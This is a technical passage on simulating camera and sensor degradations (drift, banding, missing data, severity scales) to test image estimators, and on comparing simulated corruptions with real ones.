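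Gain drift should hardly affect the spot's fitted position. In a least-squares fit that adjusts x₀, y₀ and N, with the spot's width and the background held fixed, photon noise alone gives the x position a typical error of 0.056 pixels. A gain that rises by 1% per pixel, doubling over 100 pixels, shifts x by only 0.018 pixels. A background that rises by 1 photon from each column to the next shifts it more, by 0.08 pixels.

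In satellite images, a gain error shared by all colour bands leaves the ratios between them unchanged. The usual vegetation index is the difference between near-infrared and red reflectance divided by their sum. A field that reflects 40% of near-infrared light and 10% of red has an index of 0.6, and a shared gain error doesn't change it. Adding 5 percentage points to both bands lowers the index to 0.5. An estimator of this index should have a flat curve for shared gain, but not for offset or for a gain error in one band.

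### Drift and normalisation

Many estimators standardise each image first, by subtracting its mean Ī and dividing by its standard deviation s. If the gain and offset are the same across the image, both cancel:

$$\frac{(gI+o)-(g\bar I+o)}{g\,s}=\frac{I-\bar I}{s}$$

The degradation curve is then flat. This shows robustness for position but is misleading for brightness, because standardisation removes real differences in brightness along with the drift, so a 900-photon spot looks like a 1,000-photon one apart from the noise. If the program multiplies the network's output by the stored standard deviation, it recovers the brightness, but the drift returns too. A brightness test should therefore run the whole program, from the raw frame to the final number.

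Per-image normalisation does not remove drift that varies across the image, and normalising with a fixed mean and standard deviation from the training images does not remove any drift. Local contrast equalisation is a stronger form of per-image normalisation, but Peng and colleagues warn that it can distort true differences in brightness.

The tester should apply drift before normalisation, because that is the order in a real camera. The 15-pixel-square image of the spot has a mean of 4.4 photons and a standard deviation of 13.6. If the tester standardises it and then multiplies by 0.9, every pixel moves towards the mean instead of towards zero. In photon units, the centre pixel correctly falls from 90 to 81, but an empty pixel rises from 0 to 0.4. This false background adds back the 100 photons removed by the scaling, so the total stays at 1,000 instead of falling to 900.

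*RSPDBench* (Faruk, Reza and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for satellite-image encoders, applies every degradation in the image's original units, so models with different normalisation receive the same physical defect. Its largest gain error, 15%, reduced the accuracy of an encoder called RAMEN by 17.5% on a land-cover dataset, but reduced that of another, DINOv3-Sat, by only 0.5%. Low sensitivity to gain is desirable when the output is a land-cover label, because the label does not depend on overall brightness.

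### Banding

Additive banding gives each column its own offset:

$$I'(r,c)=I(r,c)+\lambda\,\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}\,b(c)$$

The pattern b(c) has one value per column, repeated in every row. λ sets the severity, and σ_ref is a reference scale for the image's contrast, unrelated to the spot's width σ. *Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents* (Mousist, 2026) uses this operator to test a monitor for a satellite-image model. To make b, Mousist draws a Gaussian random number for each column, smooths the numbers over five columns, and rescales them to zero mean and unit standard deviation. The rescaling must come after the smoothing, because a plain average over five independent numbers reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.45, which would make the bands less than half as strong as intended.

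Mousist sets the band amplitude to A = λσ_ref, where σ_ref is the median standard deviation of the clean images. This works for satellite scenes, which fill the frame, but not for a spot surrounded by empty pixels. Enlarging the image of the spot from 15 to 31 pixels square halves its standard deviation, from 13.6 photons to 6.8, so the same λ would produce bands half as strong. It is better to specify A directly in photons for the spot.

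The effect on the least-squares fit follows from a standard approximation. If e(r,c) is a small error in each pixel, the fitted position moves by

$$\delta x\approx\frac{\sum e\,\partial\mu/\partial x_0}{\sum(\partial\mu/\partial x_0)^2},\qquad \delta y\approx\frac{\sum e\,\partial\mu/\partial y_0}{\sum(\partial\mu/\partial y_0)^2}$$

where the sums run over all pixels. The derivative ∂μ/∂x₀ is the change in each pixel's expected count as the spot moves right, so it is positive on the right of the spot and negative on the left. Column offsets that are higher on the right therefore look like a movement to the right. The derivative ∂μ/∂y₀ changes sign between the top and bottom halves of the spot, and a column offset is the same in both, so its contributions to δy cancel.

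At A = 2 photons, the smoothed pattern typically shifts the fitted x by 0.046 pixels, nearly as much as photon noise does, and leaves y unchanged. It also changes the fitted brightness by about 37 photons. Banding along rows would shift y instead of x. A network might respond differently from a least-squares fit, but the columns still contain the information needed to determine y, so if the y error grows under column banding, the fault is mostly in the network.

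Multiplicative banding comes from columns that differ in sensitivity or gain:

$$I'(r,c)=\left[1+\gamma\,b(c)\right]I(r,c)$$

Banding caused by differences in pixel sensitivity vanishes in the dark and grows with the light, including background light. Babcock, Huang and Speer (2019), in *Correcting Artifacts in Single Molecule Localization Microscopy Analysis*, measured sensitivity differences of about 4% between pixels, in a pattern of vertical stripes. They simulated spots with this pattern, using pixels 100 nanometres wide and a background of 20 photons per pixel, then fitted the spots as if all pixels were equally sensitive. The random error stayed close to its theoretical minimum, but the fitted positions were biased, mainly in x, by 13 nanometres for the dimmest spots and 2 nanometres for the brightest.

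The background explains most of the dependence on brightness. A 4% difference in sensitivity turns 20 background photons into an offset of 0.8 photons, which shifts the estimate for a dim spot more than for a bright one. But the bias mattered more for the bright spots, where it was 2.5 times the random error. Including the measured sensitivities in the fit removed the bias.

In these cameras, the more sensitive pixels had lower electronic gain, so the raw images looked more uniform than the photon counts were. Babcock and colleagues therefore applied sensitivity before the Poisson draw and gain after it. Stripes can also appear in the noise instead of the average level. *Characterization of an industry-grade CMOS camera* reports prominent stripes in a map of each pixel's noise. A tester can imitate them by giving some columns more read noise.

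### Fixed and redrawn patterns

A camera's stripes usually stay in place from frame to frame, and engineers call this fixed-pattern noise. Redrawing b(c) for every image simulates a different fault, such as electrical interference during readout. The two give the same typical error in a single frame, but they behave differently when a molecule appears at the same place in 100 frames and the program averages the positions:

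| Source of error in x | One frame | Average of 100 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Photon noise | 0.056 pixels | 0.006 pixels |
| Banding redrawn for each frame | 0.046 pixels | 0.005 pixels |
| Fixed banding | 0.046 pixels | 0.046 pixels |

Fixed patterns can create false structure. Babcock and colleagues simulated molecules scattered evenly over the camera, with brightnesses close to the detection threshold. Their software found three to four times as many molecules on highly sensitive pixels as on insensitive ones, which produced stripes in the final image. Real images of two slices of mouse brain shared the same stripes because both used the same part of the camera.

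Averaging frames exposes a fixed pattern because the molecules change from frame to frame while the pattern stays the same. *Simple, Economic, and Robust Rail-Based Setup for Super-Resolution Localization Microscopy* averaged 4,000 frames and flagged any pixel that differed by more than 3% from the median of its eight neighbours. A tester can set b(c) to this kind of average instead of a random pattern.

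Mousist adds the same random pattern to every test image. This is realistic for one camera, but a single pattern may be unusually harmless or harmful. The risk is greatest for small images with the spot always at the centre, because every image then has nearly the same shift in x. It is safer to generate several wide patterns, one per simulated camera, and place the spots at random positions along them. Each pattern needs a random seed tied to its camera, whereas photon noise needs a new seed for every image.

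### Missing pixels, lines, tiles and frames

Radiation damage to the sensor breaks single pixels, and faults in the readout electronics break whole rows or columns. Gallon and colleagues add 10 to 150 broken pixels and one to five black or white lines to images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. They chose the number of lines to imitate faults in realistic onboard electronics, but the number of broken pixels only to give their dataset enough examples, without modelling how many would really fail. Rectangular tiles go missing when a satellite link loses packets of data. *SenseBench* (Zhong, An and colleagues, 2026) fills such tiles with zeros, which suits a benchmark that tests whether models recognise the damage.

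A colour camera's interpolation spreads a broken pixel over its neighbours, so the tester should simulate broken pixels before interpolation and remove tiles after it. A hot pixel still responds to light, so it doesn't count as missing data. It has a higher offset and more noise, and both depend strongly on exposure time, according to *Photon-free (s)CMOS camera characterization for artifact reduction in high- and super-resolution microscopy*.

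Missing data should increase the uncertainty of an estimate without biasing it, and the increase depends on which pixels are missing. A dead column through the spot's centre removes 30% of the photons, which raises the smallest achievable standard errors of y and N by 20%. The standard error of x stays the same because the counts in the centre column barely change when the spot moves sideways. If a missing tile covers the whole spot, the image no longer shows where the spot is, so the stated uncertainty should be as wide as the range of possible positions.

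If a whole frame is missing, an estimator that works on single frames should return no measurement, because repeating the previous frame would count the same photons twice. An estimator that works on sequences can estimate the missing data. For lost scan lines, Reddy and Kalinin's method extends the surface at its last known slope, and the uncertainty grows with each line. A second pass, run backwards from the end of the scan, then corrects these estimates using the lines after the gap.

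### Fill values and masks

Most networks need a number in every pixel, so the tester must choose a value for the missing ones. This choice can affect the result more than the loss of the data itself. The table shows what happens to the least-squares fit when the pixel just to the right of the spot's centre, where the expected count is 68 photons, is missing. Negative shifts are to the left.

| Treatment of the missing pixel | Value used | Shift in x | Fitted brightness |
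|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −0.22 pixels | 904 |
| Mean of the remaining pixels | 4 | −0.20 pixels | 910 |
| Mean of its four neighbours | 55 | −0.04 pixels | 981 |
| Left out of the fit | none | 0 | 1,000 |

The fit that leaves the pixel out has lost as much data as the others, but it is unbiased and its standard error in x rises by only about 2%. The shift of 0.22 pixels comes almost entirely from the zero, which the fit treats as a measurement of no light instead of a missing value. Zero is a normal count in the dark area around the spot, but at a pixel where 68 photons are expected, its probability is about 10⁻³⁰, so no training image would have contained a zero there. If the whole column next to the centre is missing and filled with zeros, the fitted position moves by half a pixel.

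Interpolation works well for isolated missing pixels, but across a large missing tile it produces a smooth, plausible background where the spot should be, and nothing in the network's input indicates that data are missing.

The meaning of a zero also depends on when the tester writes it. If the camera adds an offset of 100 levels and one level is one photon, a zero in the raw file becomes −100 photons once the program subtracts the offset. If the tester writes the zero after standardising with the training mean, it represents average brightness. *MEOX* (Albughdadi, 2026), a network for satellite images, therefore fills gaps with zeros only after recording them in a mask, a second array that marks each pixel as valid or missing.

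Fill values affect classifiers too. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) blanked small parts of photographs and found that convolutional networks gave wrong labels whichever part was missing, apparently because they relied more on the pattern of blanks than on the rest of the picture. The fill colour can also bias the label. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), a network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse when the fill was black. Networks trained on images with grey patches coped well with large grey areas, so a good score with one fill may only reflect the training data.

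*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) lists more elaborate fills, including random noise, realistic content from a second model, and averaging the output over many plausible values. It also lists networks built or retrained to handle masks. Retraining changes the estimator, so someone testing a frozen network with no mask input can only compare fills.

Albughdadi separated the two effects directly. The network maps land cover from one optical and two radar images. The score is the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over land-cover classes. The two tests below differed only in the mask; both had zeros in the missing patches.

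| Optical data | Mask | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | correct | 30.45% |
| 75% of patches missing | marks them as missing | 26.53% |
| 75% of patches missing | marks them as valid | 19.42% |
| Left out entirely | not needed | 24.79% |

When the mask correctly marked the gaps as missing, the score fell by 3.9 points. Marking the zeros as valid lowered it by another 7.1, so nearly two-thirds of the total drop came from the network treating the zeros as real data. The network then did worse than with no optical image at all. It gave the blank patches about 28% of the weight when combining the three images, compared with 0.3% when the mask marked them as missing. A test that fills gaps with zeros without marking them as missing can therefore greatly overstate the effect of missing data. The gaps were random squares of 4 by 4 pixels, so the result doesn't show how the network would handle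 real cloud.

A mask can reduce the weight of damaged data instead of removing it. Reddy and Kalinin give each scan line a quality score q between 0 and 1 and divide the line's measurement variance by q. A line with q = 0.01 is treated as if its variance were 100 times larger, so a damaged line can still contribute a little.

The tester should run the spot network at least twice with the same pixels removed, filling them with zeros in one run and interpolated values in another. If the network accepts a mask, another run should use one. Because the same data are missing each time, differences between the runs come from how the missing pixels are handled.

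### Adding the operators to the chain

The code below extends the earlier simulation for a noiseless scene. `mu` is the expected photon count after blur, and `q` is again the fraction of the exposure that remains.

```
# once for each simulated camera
pattern = new_generator(camera_seed)
b = smooth(pattern.normal(0, 1, n_columns), 5)
b = (b - mean(b)) / std(b)

# for each frame
light = lamp(t) * sensitivity * q * mu + stray_light(t)
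k     = rng.poisson(light)
z     = gain(t) * (k + rng.normal(0, r)) + zero_shift(t)
z     = z + A * b                         # same b in every row
image = digitise(z)                       # offset, rounding, clipping
image[missing] = fill_value
mask[missing]  = 0
output = estimator(normalise(image), mask)
```

A uniform scene again provides a quick check of the banding code. With 100 photons per pixel and 400 rows, photon noise alone gives the column averages a standard deviation of 0.5 photons. Banding with A = 2 photons raises this to 2.1 and leaves the row averages unchanged. After averaging 100 frames, the standard deviation should still be about 2 photons. If it has fallen to about 0.2, the code is redrawing the pattern for every frame.

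## Choosing severity levels and checking them against real images

Each operator in the simulation needs a strength, such as a photon count, a blur width or a number of dead columns. Many benchmarks instead offer levels from 1 to 5. Level 3 is usually stronger than level 1 of the same operator, but the number has no meaning outside the software that defines it.

### What the levels measure

Becker and colleagues measured how much each severity level changes an image. They applied 59 degradations from three existing libraries to everyday photographs at five levels and compared the results with the originals in three ways.

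Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the mean squared difference between corresponding pixels, MSE, and on the largest possible pixel value, L:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

The unit is the decibel (dB), and a lower value means a stronger degradation. At 20 dB the typical pixel error is 10% of the full range, and at 14 dB it is 20%.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. For two windows with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂, it is

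$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_1\mu_2+C_1)(2\sigma_{12}+C_2)}{(\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2+C_1)(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+C_2)}$$

averaged over the image. Identical images score 1. The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero and are proportional to L². Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a neural network trained on photographs and measures the distance between the network's internal responses. Despite its name it is a distance, so identical images score 0.

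Here are some of the PSNR results, in decibels. The second Gaussian blur comes from a library made for research on how people judge image quality, and the other rows come from ImageNet-C's family of corruptions.

| Degradation | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Gaussian blur | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
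| Gaussian blur, image-quality library | 50.0 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Glass blur | 23.5 | 23.7 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| Colour saturation | 22.9 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.5 | 12.7 |
| Elastic stretching | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |

Level 3 is 15.8 dB for noise and 22.9 dB for blur, a fivefold difference in squared error. Level 3 of one of the two Gaussian blurs is about as strong as level 1 of the other. The first Gaussian blur loses 3.3 dB between levels 1 and 2 but only 0.9 dB between levels 3 and 4, so a degradation curve plotted against level would bend because of the uneven spacing alone. Sometimes a higher level is also milder. Level 3 of the saturation change is milder than level 2 by all three measures, and elastic stretching is strongest at level 2.

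Measuring the levels can also expose software faults. In the image-quality library, JPEG compression scored below 5 dB at every level. That is worse than a uniform mid-grey picture, which can't score below 6 dB because no pixel is wrong by more than half the range. Five of the library's 24 operators made no measurable difference at any level. Both results seem to come from coding errors or from pixel values passed in the wrong range.

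SSIM needs similar caution. At level 5 the two Gaussian blurs are close in PSNR (20.8 and 21.3 dB) and in LPIPS (0.54 and 0.49), yet SSIM falls by 0.03 for one and 0.39 for the other. A likely cause is that the two calculations assumed different values of L. If L is far too large, C₁ and C₂ swamp the other terms and push SSIM towards 1. A tester who reports SSIM should state L and the window size.

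### Image distance and task difficulty

Redefining the levels so that each step causes the same loss, say 3 dB, would make the changes to the image comparable, but not their effects on the task. Becker and colleagues call their measurements "descriptive rather than predictive".

Suppose a fault adds 30 photons to one pixel of the 15 × 15 pixel image of the spot. The PSNR is the same whether that pixel is in a corner or just to the right of the spot's centre. The fault in the corner doesn't change the position estimated by a least-squares fit, but the one beside the centre moves it by 0.09 pixels, which is more than the typical error from photon noise.

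Blur and low light give a less extreme example. Blurring the spot by 1.5 pixels, or cutting its exposure to 9% and rescaling, lowers the PSNR to about 22 dB (measured against the noiseless spot, with L set to its peak of 90 photons). The fit's typical error in x is 0.085 pixels for the blurred spot, if the fit uses the correct width, and 0.18 pixels for the dim one. PSNR also depends on how much empty background surrounds the spot. Enlarging the unblurred, full-exposure image from 15 to 31 pixels square raises its PSNR by 6 dB but doesn't make the position easier to find.

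Similarity scores can also rise when an image loses detail. Mattiussi and Ghotra (2026), in *QICOM*, smoothed a noisy synthetic scan with Gaussian filters of 0.65 and 1.5 pixels. The stronger filter raised SSIM from 0.87 to 0.91, although the mean squared error grew from 15.8 to 18.4 and the error in fine detail rose by 38%. *Multi-Marker Similarity enables reduced-reference and interpretable image quality assessment in optical microscopy* (2025) found that SSIM and the correlation between pixel values also favour smoothed images in optical microscopy. A severity scale built on SSIM would therefore understate blur in particular.

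Medical imaging has dealt with this problem for longer. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes how well an image serves a specific task, how good it looks to a reader, and how it scores on a metric. These assessments don't always agree, and only the task-based one shows whether a doctor could find a lesion. *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) describes a common task-based standard, the ideal observer, a mathematical procedure that makes the best possible decision from the data. Noise removal can raise an image's PSNR but not the ideal observer's performance, because processing can't add information about the scene.

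### Setting the range from the instrument's records

For a measuring instrument, physical units avoid most of these difficulties. The range to test should come from the instrument's own records:

| Degradation | Where to measure it | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Photon noise | fitted brightness of isolated molecules; background in empty areas | photons |
| Blur | width of small fluorescent beads in routine focus checks | pixels |
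| Intensity drift | frames of a uniform field, repeated over weeks | percent of gain; photons of offset |
| Banding | averages of many frames, with the shutter closed and under uniform light | photons; percent of gain |
| Missing data | maps of dead pixels; logs of dropped frames | share of pixels or frames |

A bead's measured width includes the normal width of the spot. If the beads measure 1.6 pixels instead of the normal 1.3, the added blur is √(1.6² − 1.3²), or about 0.9 pixels.

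The records are biased towards good data. Detection software misses the dimmest molecules, so a histogram of fitted brightness stops near the detection threshold even if many molecules are dimmer. Operators delete blurred recordings, and frames that never arrived are missing from the archive. The survey should therefore include rejected frames and error logs, and the brightness range should extend below the faintest molecule on file.

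*CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) sets severities in a similar way for software that counts people in photographs. It sets low light and video compression using the camera's or encoder's own control values. It scales the length of motion blur to the typical spacing between heads in each picture, because a 10-pixel smear that ruins a picture of a dense crowd hardly affects one of a sparse crowd. For simulated rain and snow, Hasan and Peng kept contrast, brightness and colour within the ranges they found in real bad-weather photographs. Even so, they warn that their three levels don't imply equal difficulty across corruptions. Averaged over levels, distant defocus raised counting error by 99% and cast shadows raised it by 12%, but this difference depends partly on the severities they chose.

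Severity levels can also be spaced by relative size. Halving the exposure multiplies the fit's photon-noise error by 1.41, so exposures of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 give even steps. Equal steps in blur width do not widen the spot by equal ratios, because the variances of the blur and the spot add. A blur of 0.5 pixels widens the spot by only 7%. To widen it by 25% at each step, the tester needs blurs of 1.0, 1.6, 2.2 and 2.9 pixels.

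Suppose 95% of the recorded molecules have more than 250 photons. Cutting the exposure to 1/4 then reduces the 1,000-photon spot to 250 photons, the edge of normal use, and 1/8 and 1/16 go beyond it. The sweep should continue until the estimator meets a failure criterion fixed in advance, such as a typical position error above 0.2 pixels. Otherwise, the tester can't know whether the safety margin is a factor of 1.1 or 10. Once two neighbouring levels bracket the failure, testing a few levels between them locates it more precisely.

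Fixed severity scales often end too early. Becker and colleagues note that object detectors may stay fairly stable up to level 5 and then degrade sharply. They tried to extend the scale by continuing its steps in PSNR, but most of the libraries had no stronger settings.

The extreme levels need a check that the answer is still recoverable. With a read noise of 2 photons, the least-squares fit to a 10-photon spot has a typical error of about 1.9 pixels. If the molecules scatter around the centre of the image by 2 pixels, always guessing the centre does almost as well, so a low error at that level would be suspicious.

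The label must also still be correct after the image is degraded. For blur, the tester can compute the noiseless image's centre of mass and total intensity before and after blurring. If either changes, the label is wrong or the code has a fault. In object detection, part of the performance loss measured under elastic stretching occurs because the labels no longer match the stretched images.

When a degradation removes part of what the label describes, the tester can correct the label. Hasan and Peng used 23 corruptions, seven of which hide people or push them out of the frame. For those seven, they removed the missing people from the recorded count, then divided the average counting error by the fraction still visible. An error of 40 people with 20% hidden becomes 50. *Hard, Yet Reducible* (2026) filters its synthetic images with a similar validity check, and points out that severe degradation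 alone doesn't make a label invalid.

### Laying out the runs

Using the same images at every severity, called pairing, also reduces the number of images a test needs. If an image's clean and degraded errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, pairing reduces the variance of their difference to a fifth of what it would be with separate sets of images, so an unpaired test would need five times as many images for the same precision.

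Noise needs repeated draws, but the best number depends on what is scarce. With n scenes and m draws for each, the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{V_{\text{scene}}}{n}+\frac{V_{\text{noise}}}{nm}$$

where the first term comes from differences between scenes and the second from differences between draws of the same scene. Simulated spots cost nothing, so 1,000 positions with one draw each are better than 100 positions with ten. Real reference images may be few, and extra draws then reduce only the second term. A smaller set of scenes with many draws is still useful for separating a constant shift from random scatter at a given position. As for precision, a standard deviation from 1,000 independent errors is itself uncertain by about 2%, and one from 100 errors by about 7%.

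Testers should fix the random seeds and save them with the settings so that others can rebuild every image. Becker and colleagues recommend reporting the software library, its severity scale, the choice of images, the distortion measures and the order of any combined operations.

Single sweeps come first, with one degradation at a time and everything else at its reference value. The alternative is to test every combination, which quickly becomes expensive. Five degradations at five levels make 5 × 5 = 25 conditions in single sweeps and 5⁵ = 3,125 in a full grid. With 1,000 images, ten noise draws each, and an estimator that handles 100 images a second, the costs are:

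| Layout | Conditions | Estimator runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sweeps | 25 | 250,000 | 42 minutes |
| All ten pairs of degradations | 250 | 2.5 million | 7 hours |
| Full grid | 3,125 | 31 million | 3.6 days |

These counts leave out the clean condition. Adding a zero level to each degradation raises the full grid to 6⁵ = 7,776 conditions. A full grid is practical for a fast spot estimator, but a program that needs a second per image would take about a year to complete the 3,125 conditions without zero levels.

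Varying one degradation at a time misses interactions, however, and some are large. At full exposure, the smoothed banding of 2 photons shifts the fitted x by 0.046 pixels, slightly less than the 0.056 pixels from photon noise. At a quarter of the exposure, the photon-noise error doubles to 0.11 pixels. The banding shift quadruples to 0.18 pixels and becomes the larger of the two, because the banding comes from the electronics and stays at 2 photons while the spot becomes four times dimmer.

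Low light with banding is therefore a pair to test. Pairs with a common cause are also worth testing, such as the low light and motion blur of a long exposure at night, as are pairs that occur together in the records. Three levels of each degradation, or nine conditions per pair, are usually enough to reveal an interaction. The operators should follow the order in which the degradations physically occur.

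Some benchmarks rotate through the degradations and severity levels, applying only one combination to each image. This covers many conditions in little time, but no image is tested at more than one severity, so the method is better suited to quick screening than to measuring a degradation curve.

### Overlapping degradations

Adding more degradations doesn't always make a test broader. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured how far two corruptions test the same weakness. They trained three copies of a network: one on clean images only, one with corruption 1 added to its training images, and one with corruption 2. The robustness R of a network to a corruption is its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The overlap is then

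$$O=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_2^{(1)}-R_2^{(0)}}{R_2^{(2)}-R_2^{(0)}}+\frac{R_1^{(2)}-R_1^{(0)}}{R_1^{(1)}-R_1^{(0)}}\right)\right\}$$

where the subscript is the test corruption and the superscript the training corruption, with 0 for clean training. Suppose the clean-trained network keeps 50% of its accuracy under defocus. A copy trained on defocus keeps 90%, and a copy trained on motion blur keeps 80%. Motion-blur training then brings 30 of the 40 points that defocus training does, a ratio of 0.75. If the ratio in the other direction is 0.65, the overlap is 0.70.

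Eight of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C overlap heavily: the noises, the blurs and pixelation. Robustness to fine-grained damage therefore counts eight times in a network's score. The study checked this on four networks that other researchers had designed to be robust. Their error scores, measured relative to an older network's, improved by 10 to 22 points on the eight overlapping corruptions but only by 5 to 10 on the other seven. One network, trained on deliberately difficult noise, improved by 21 points on the eight and 5 on the seven, an average of 13.5 over all 15. Counting the eight as a single corruption would cut that average to 7.

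The score can also reveal corruptions that a benchmark doesn't cover. A solid border around the picture and a solid square over it did not overlap with any corruption in ImageNet-C, and three of the four robust networks did worse than the ordinary one on both. These corruptions resemble missing tiles, so a good average over noise and blur is no evidence that a network can handle missing data.

Calculating the scores took two weeks on one graphics processor, mostly to train the networks. If several trained estimators already exist, testing them all to see which degradations rank them alike takes less computation. In the spot example, Gaussian blur and slight defocus would probably overlap almost completely, while column banding would not overlap with either. The simplest way to avoid counting overlapping degradations twice is to publish a separate curve for each degradation. A tester who needs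 a single average should weight each group of near-duplicates as one degradation.

### Testing the simulation on real images

A simulated degradation assumes how the instrument behaves, and the tester can check that assumption under a few real conditions. For photon noise, the tester can compare a short and a long exposure of the same scene. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Probabilistic denoising for reliable signal extraction in spectroscopy*, did this with an instrument that records the energy and direction of electrons knocked out of a material by light. Their network received a 12-second scan with an average of 0.02 electrons per data point, so about 98% of the points were empty. The reference was a five-hour scan of the same sample. The network's one-standard-error intervals contained the reference value 64.7% of the time, close to the ideal 68%. In a separate test, Kim and Kim drew random subsets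 of the five-hour data to imitate shorter scans. Comparing a random 1/1,500 of that data with the real 12-second scan would test how accurate the simulation is.

For the spot, a bead fixed to a glass slide can serve as the scene. Averaging the fitted positions from 400 full exposures gives its position to about 0.003 pixels. The tester also takes 400 exposures at a quarter of the length, alternating them with the full ones so that slow movement of the slide doesn't affect one set more than the other. The full exposures are then thinned to a quarter of their photon counts. The fitted x should scatter by about 0.11 pixels in both the short and the thinned sets. With 400 frames in each, a difference in scatter of more than about 10% is unlikely to be chance.

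Blur needs a similar comparison. The tester can produce real defocus by moving the focus in known steps, then compare the bead's profile at each step with the simulated kernel. For motion blur, *Retrieval Robust to Object Motion Blur* (2024) filmed 35 moving objects at 240 frames per second and averaged between 1 and 200 consecutive frames. This blur comes from real motion, but the paper's severity formula for synthetic images did not work on the films, so people sorted the images into six levels by eye. Averaging frames also reduces noise, but not in the same way as a single long exposure would.

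*Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring* (2022) recorded real blurred photographs together with sharp frames from the same moment to compare synthetic and real blur directly. Simulating saturated highlights and the camera's processing made networks trained on synthetic blur much better at sharpening real photographs. A gap between synthetic and real blur remained, and its causes are not fully known.

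A more general approach is to photograph known pictures under controlled conditions. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) created the ImageNet-ES dataset by displaying 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen and photographing them 202,000 times. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) explains that part of the dataset is a full grid of three sensitivities, three shutter speeds and three apertures, or 27 settings for each scene. The shutter speeds range from 1/4 to 1/1000 of a second, which changes the light 250-fold. A screen produces its own light, which limits the effect of room lighting, so *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) added 192,000 photographs of objects that don't glow, under six kinds of lighting. One camera control can change several degradations at once. For example, a wider aperture admits more light but also blurs whatever is out of focus. These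 photographs are therefore better for checking a whole simulation than for measuring one degradation.

Banding, drift and dropped data are hard to produce on demand, so archived faulty frames are the best source of examples. The true answer for such a frame is usually unknown, but if a molecule stays lit through the fault, its average position in the good frames before and after can be used instead. The tester can also copy a fault, such as a map of dead pixels or a measured column pattern, onto clean frames with known answers.

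### Evidence on simulated and real degradation

Image classification researchers have disputed since 2020 whether success on simulated corruptions carries over to real images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. More accurate networks tend to do better on every test, so they measured how far each network exceeded the accuracy expected from its score on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The excess on simulated corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with the excess on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

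That result provides little evidence about whether simulated blur predicts real blur, because ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in its choice of pictures, not in noise or blur. The study leaves open the possibility that particular corruptions predict particular natural changes. Its main objection is to treating an average over many corruptions as a general measure of robustness.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reports a more relevant test in response, using real blurry photographs. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes the test, which used 1,000 pictures from Flickr and four ways of improving a network, including larger models and more varied training images. All four helped on both ImageNet-C and the real blur. This only weakly supports the simulation because, with no method failing on either set, the comparison couldn't show whether a method that fails on real blur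 would also fail on ImageNet-C.

The choice of corruptions matters as well. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici followed up the overlap study with *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), in which they sorted 40 corruptions into six groups and built benchmarks with three from each. Across five natural test sets, the average correlation with natural robustness was 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the better of two existing benchmarks. On ImageNetV2 the existing benchmarks did better, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.92. Both are far above the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found on the same pictures. The follow-up used a different set of networks and measured robustness as the plain drop in accuracy, so the correlation evidently depends on how a study defines robustness.

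Street scenes allow a closer match between simulated and real conditions. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared networks that label every pixel of a street photograph. The average score over 15 simulated corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with the score on real bad weather and darkness, and the authors concluded that simulation is a reliable substitute. The results for individual conditions are more mixed:

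| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The last row is not surprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, which is more surprising. Agnihotri and colleagues used only severity 3 and didn't correct for accuracy on clean images, so some of the correlation may arise because better networks tend to do better on all kinds of images.

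The most recent evidence is also divided. In *GRAPE-Bench*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about driving videos with simulated and real rain, snow, fog and darkness. One model beat another in all four simulated conditions but lost to it in all four real ones. The difference between simulated and real weather may not be the only cause of this reversal, because the two sets of videos came from different collections and had different questions. On the other hand, training one model on the simulated videos raised its accuracy on the real ones from 76.7% to 81.1%, although practice with the style of question may account for part of that gain.

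Measurement tasks can show much larger gaps. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) trained an estimator of a spacecraft's orientation on computer-generated pictures and tested it on photographs of a physical model under a lamp. The estimator's errors on the photographs were about 1 radian, or 57 degrees. According to the paper, uncertainty has to be checked under the real change in conditions, because otherwise a wrong orientation can come with a narrow uncertainty interval.

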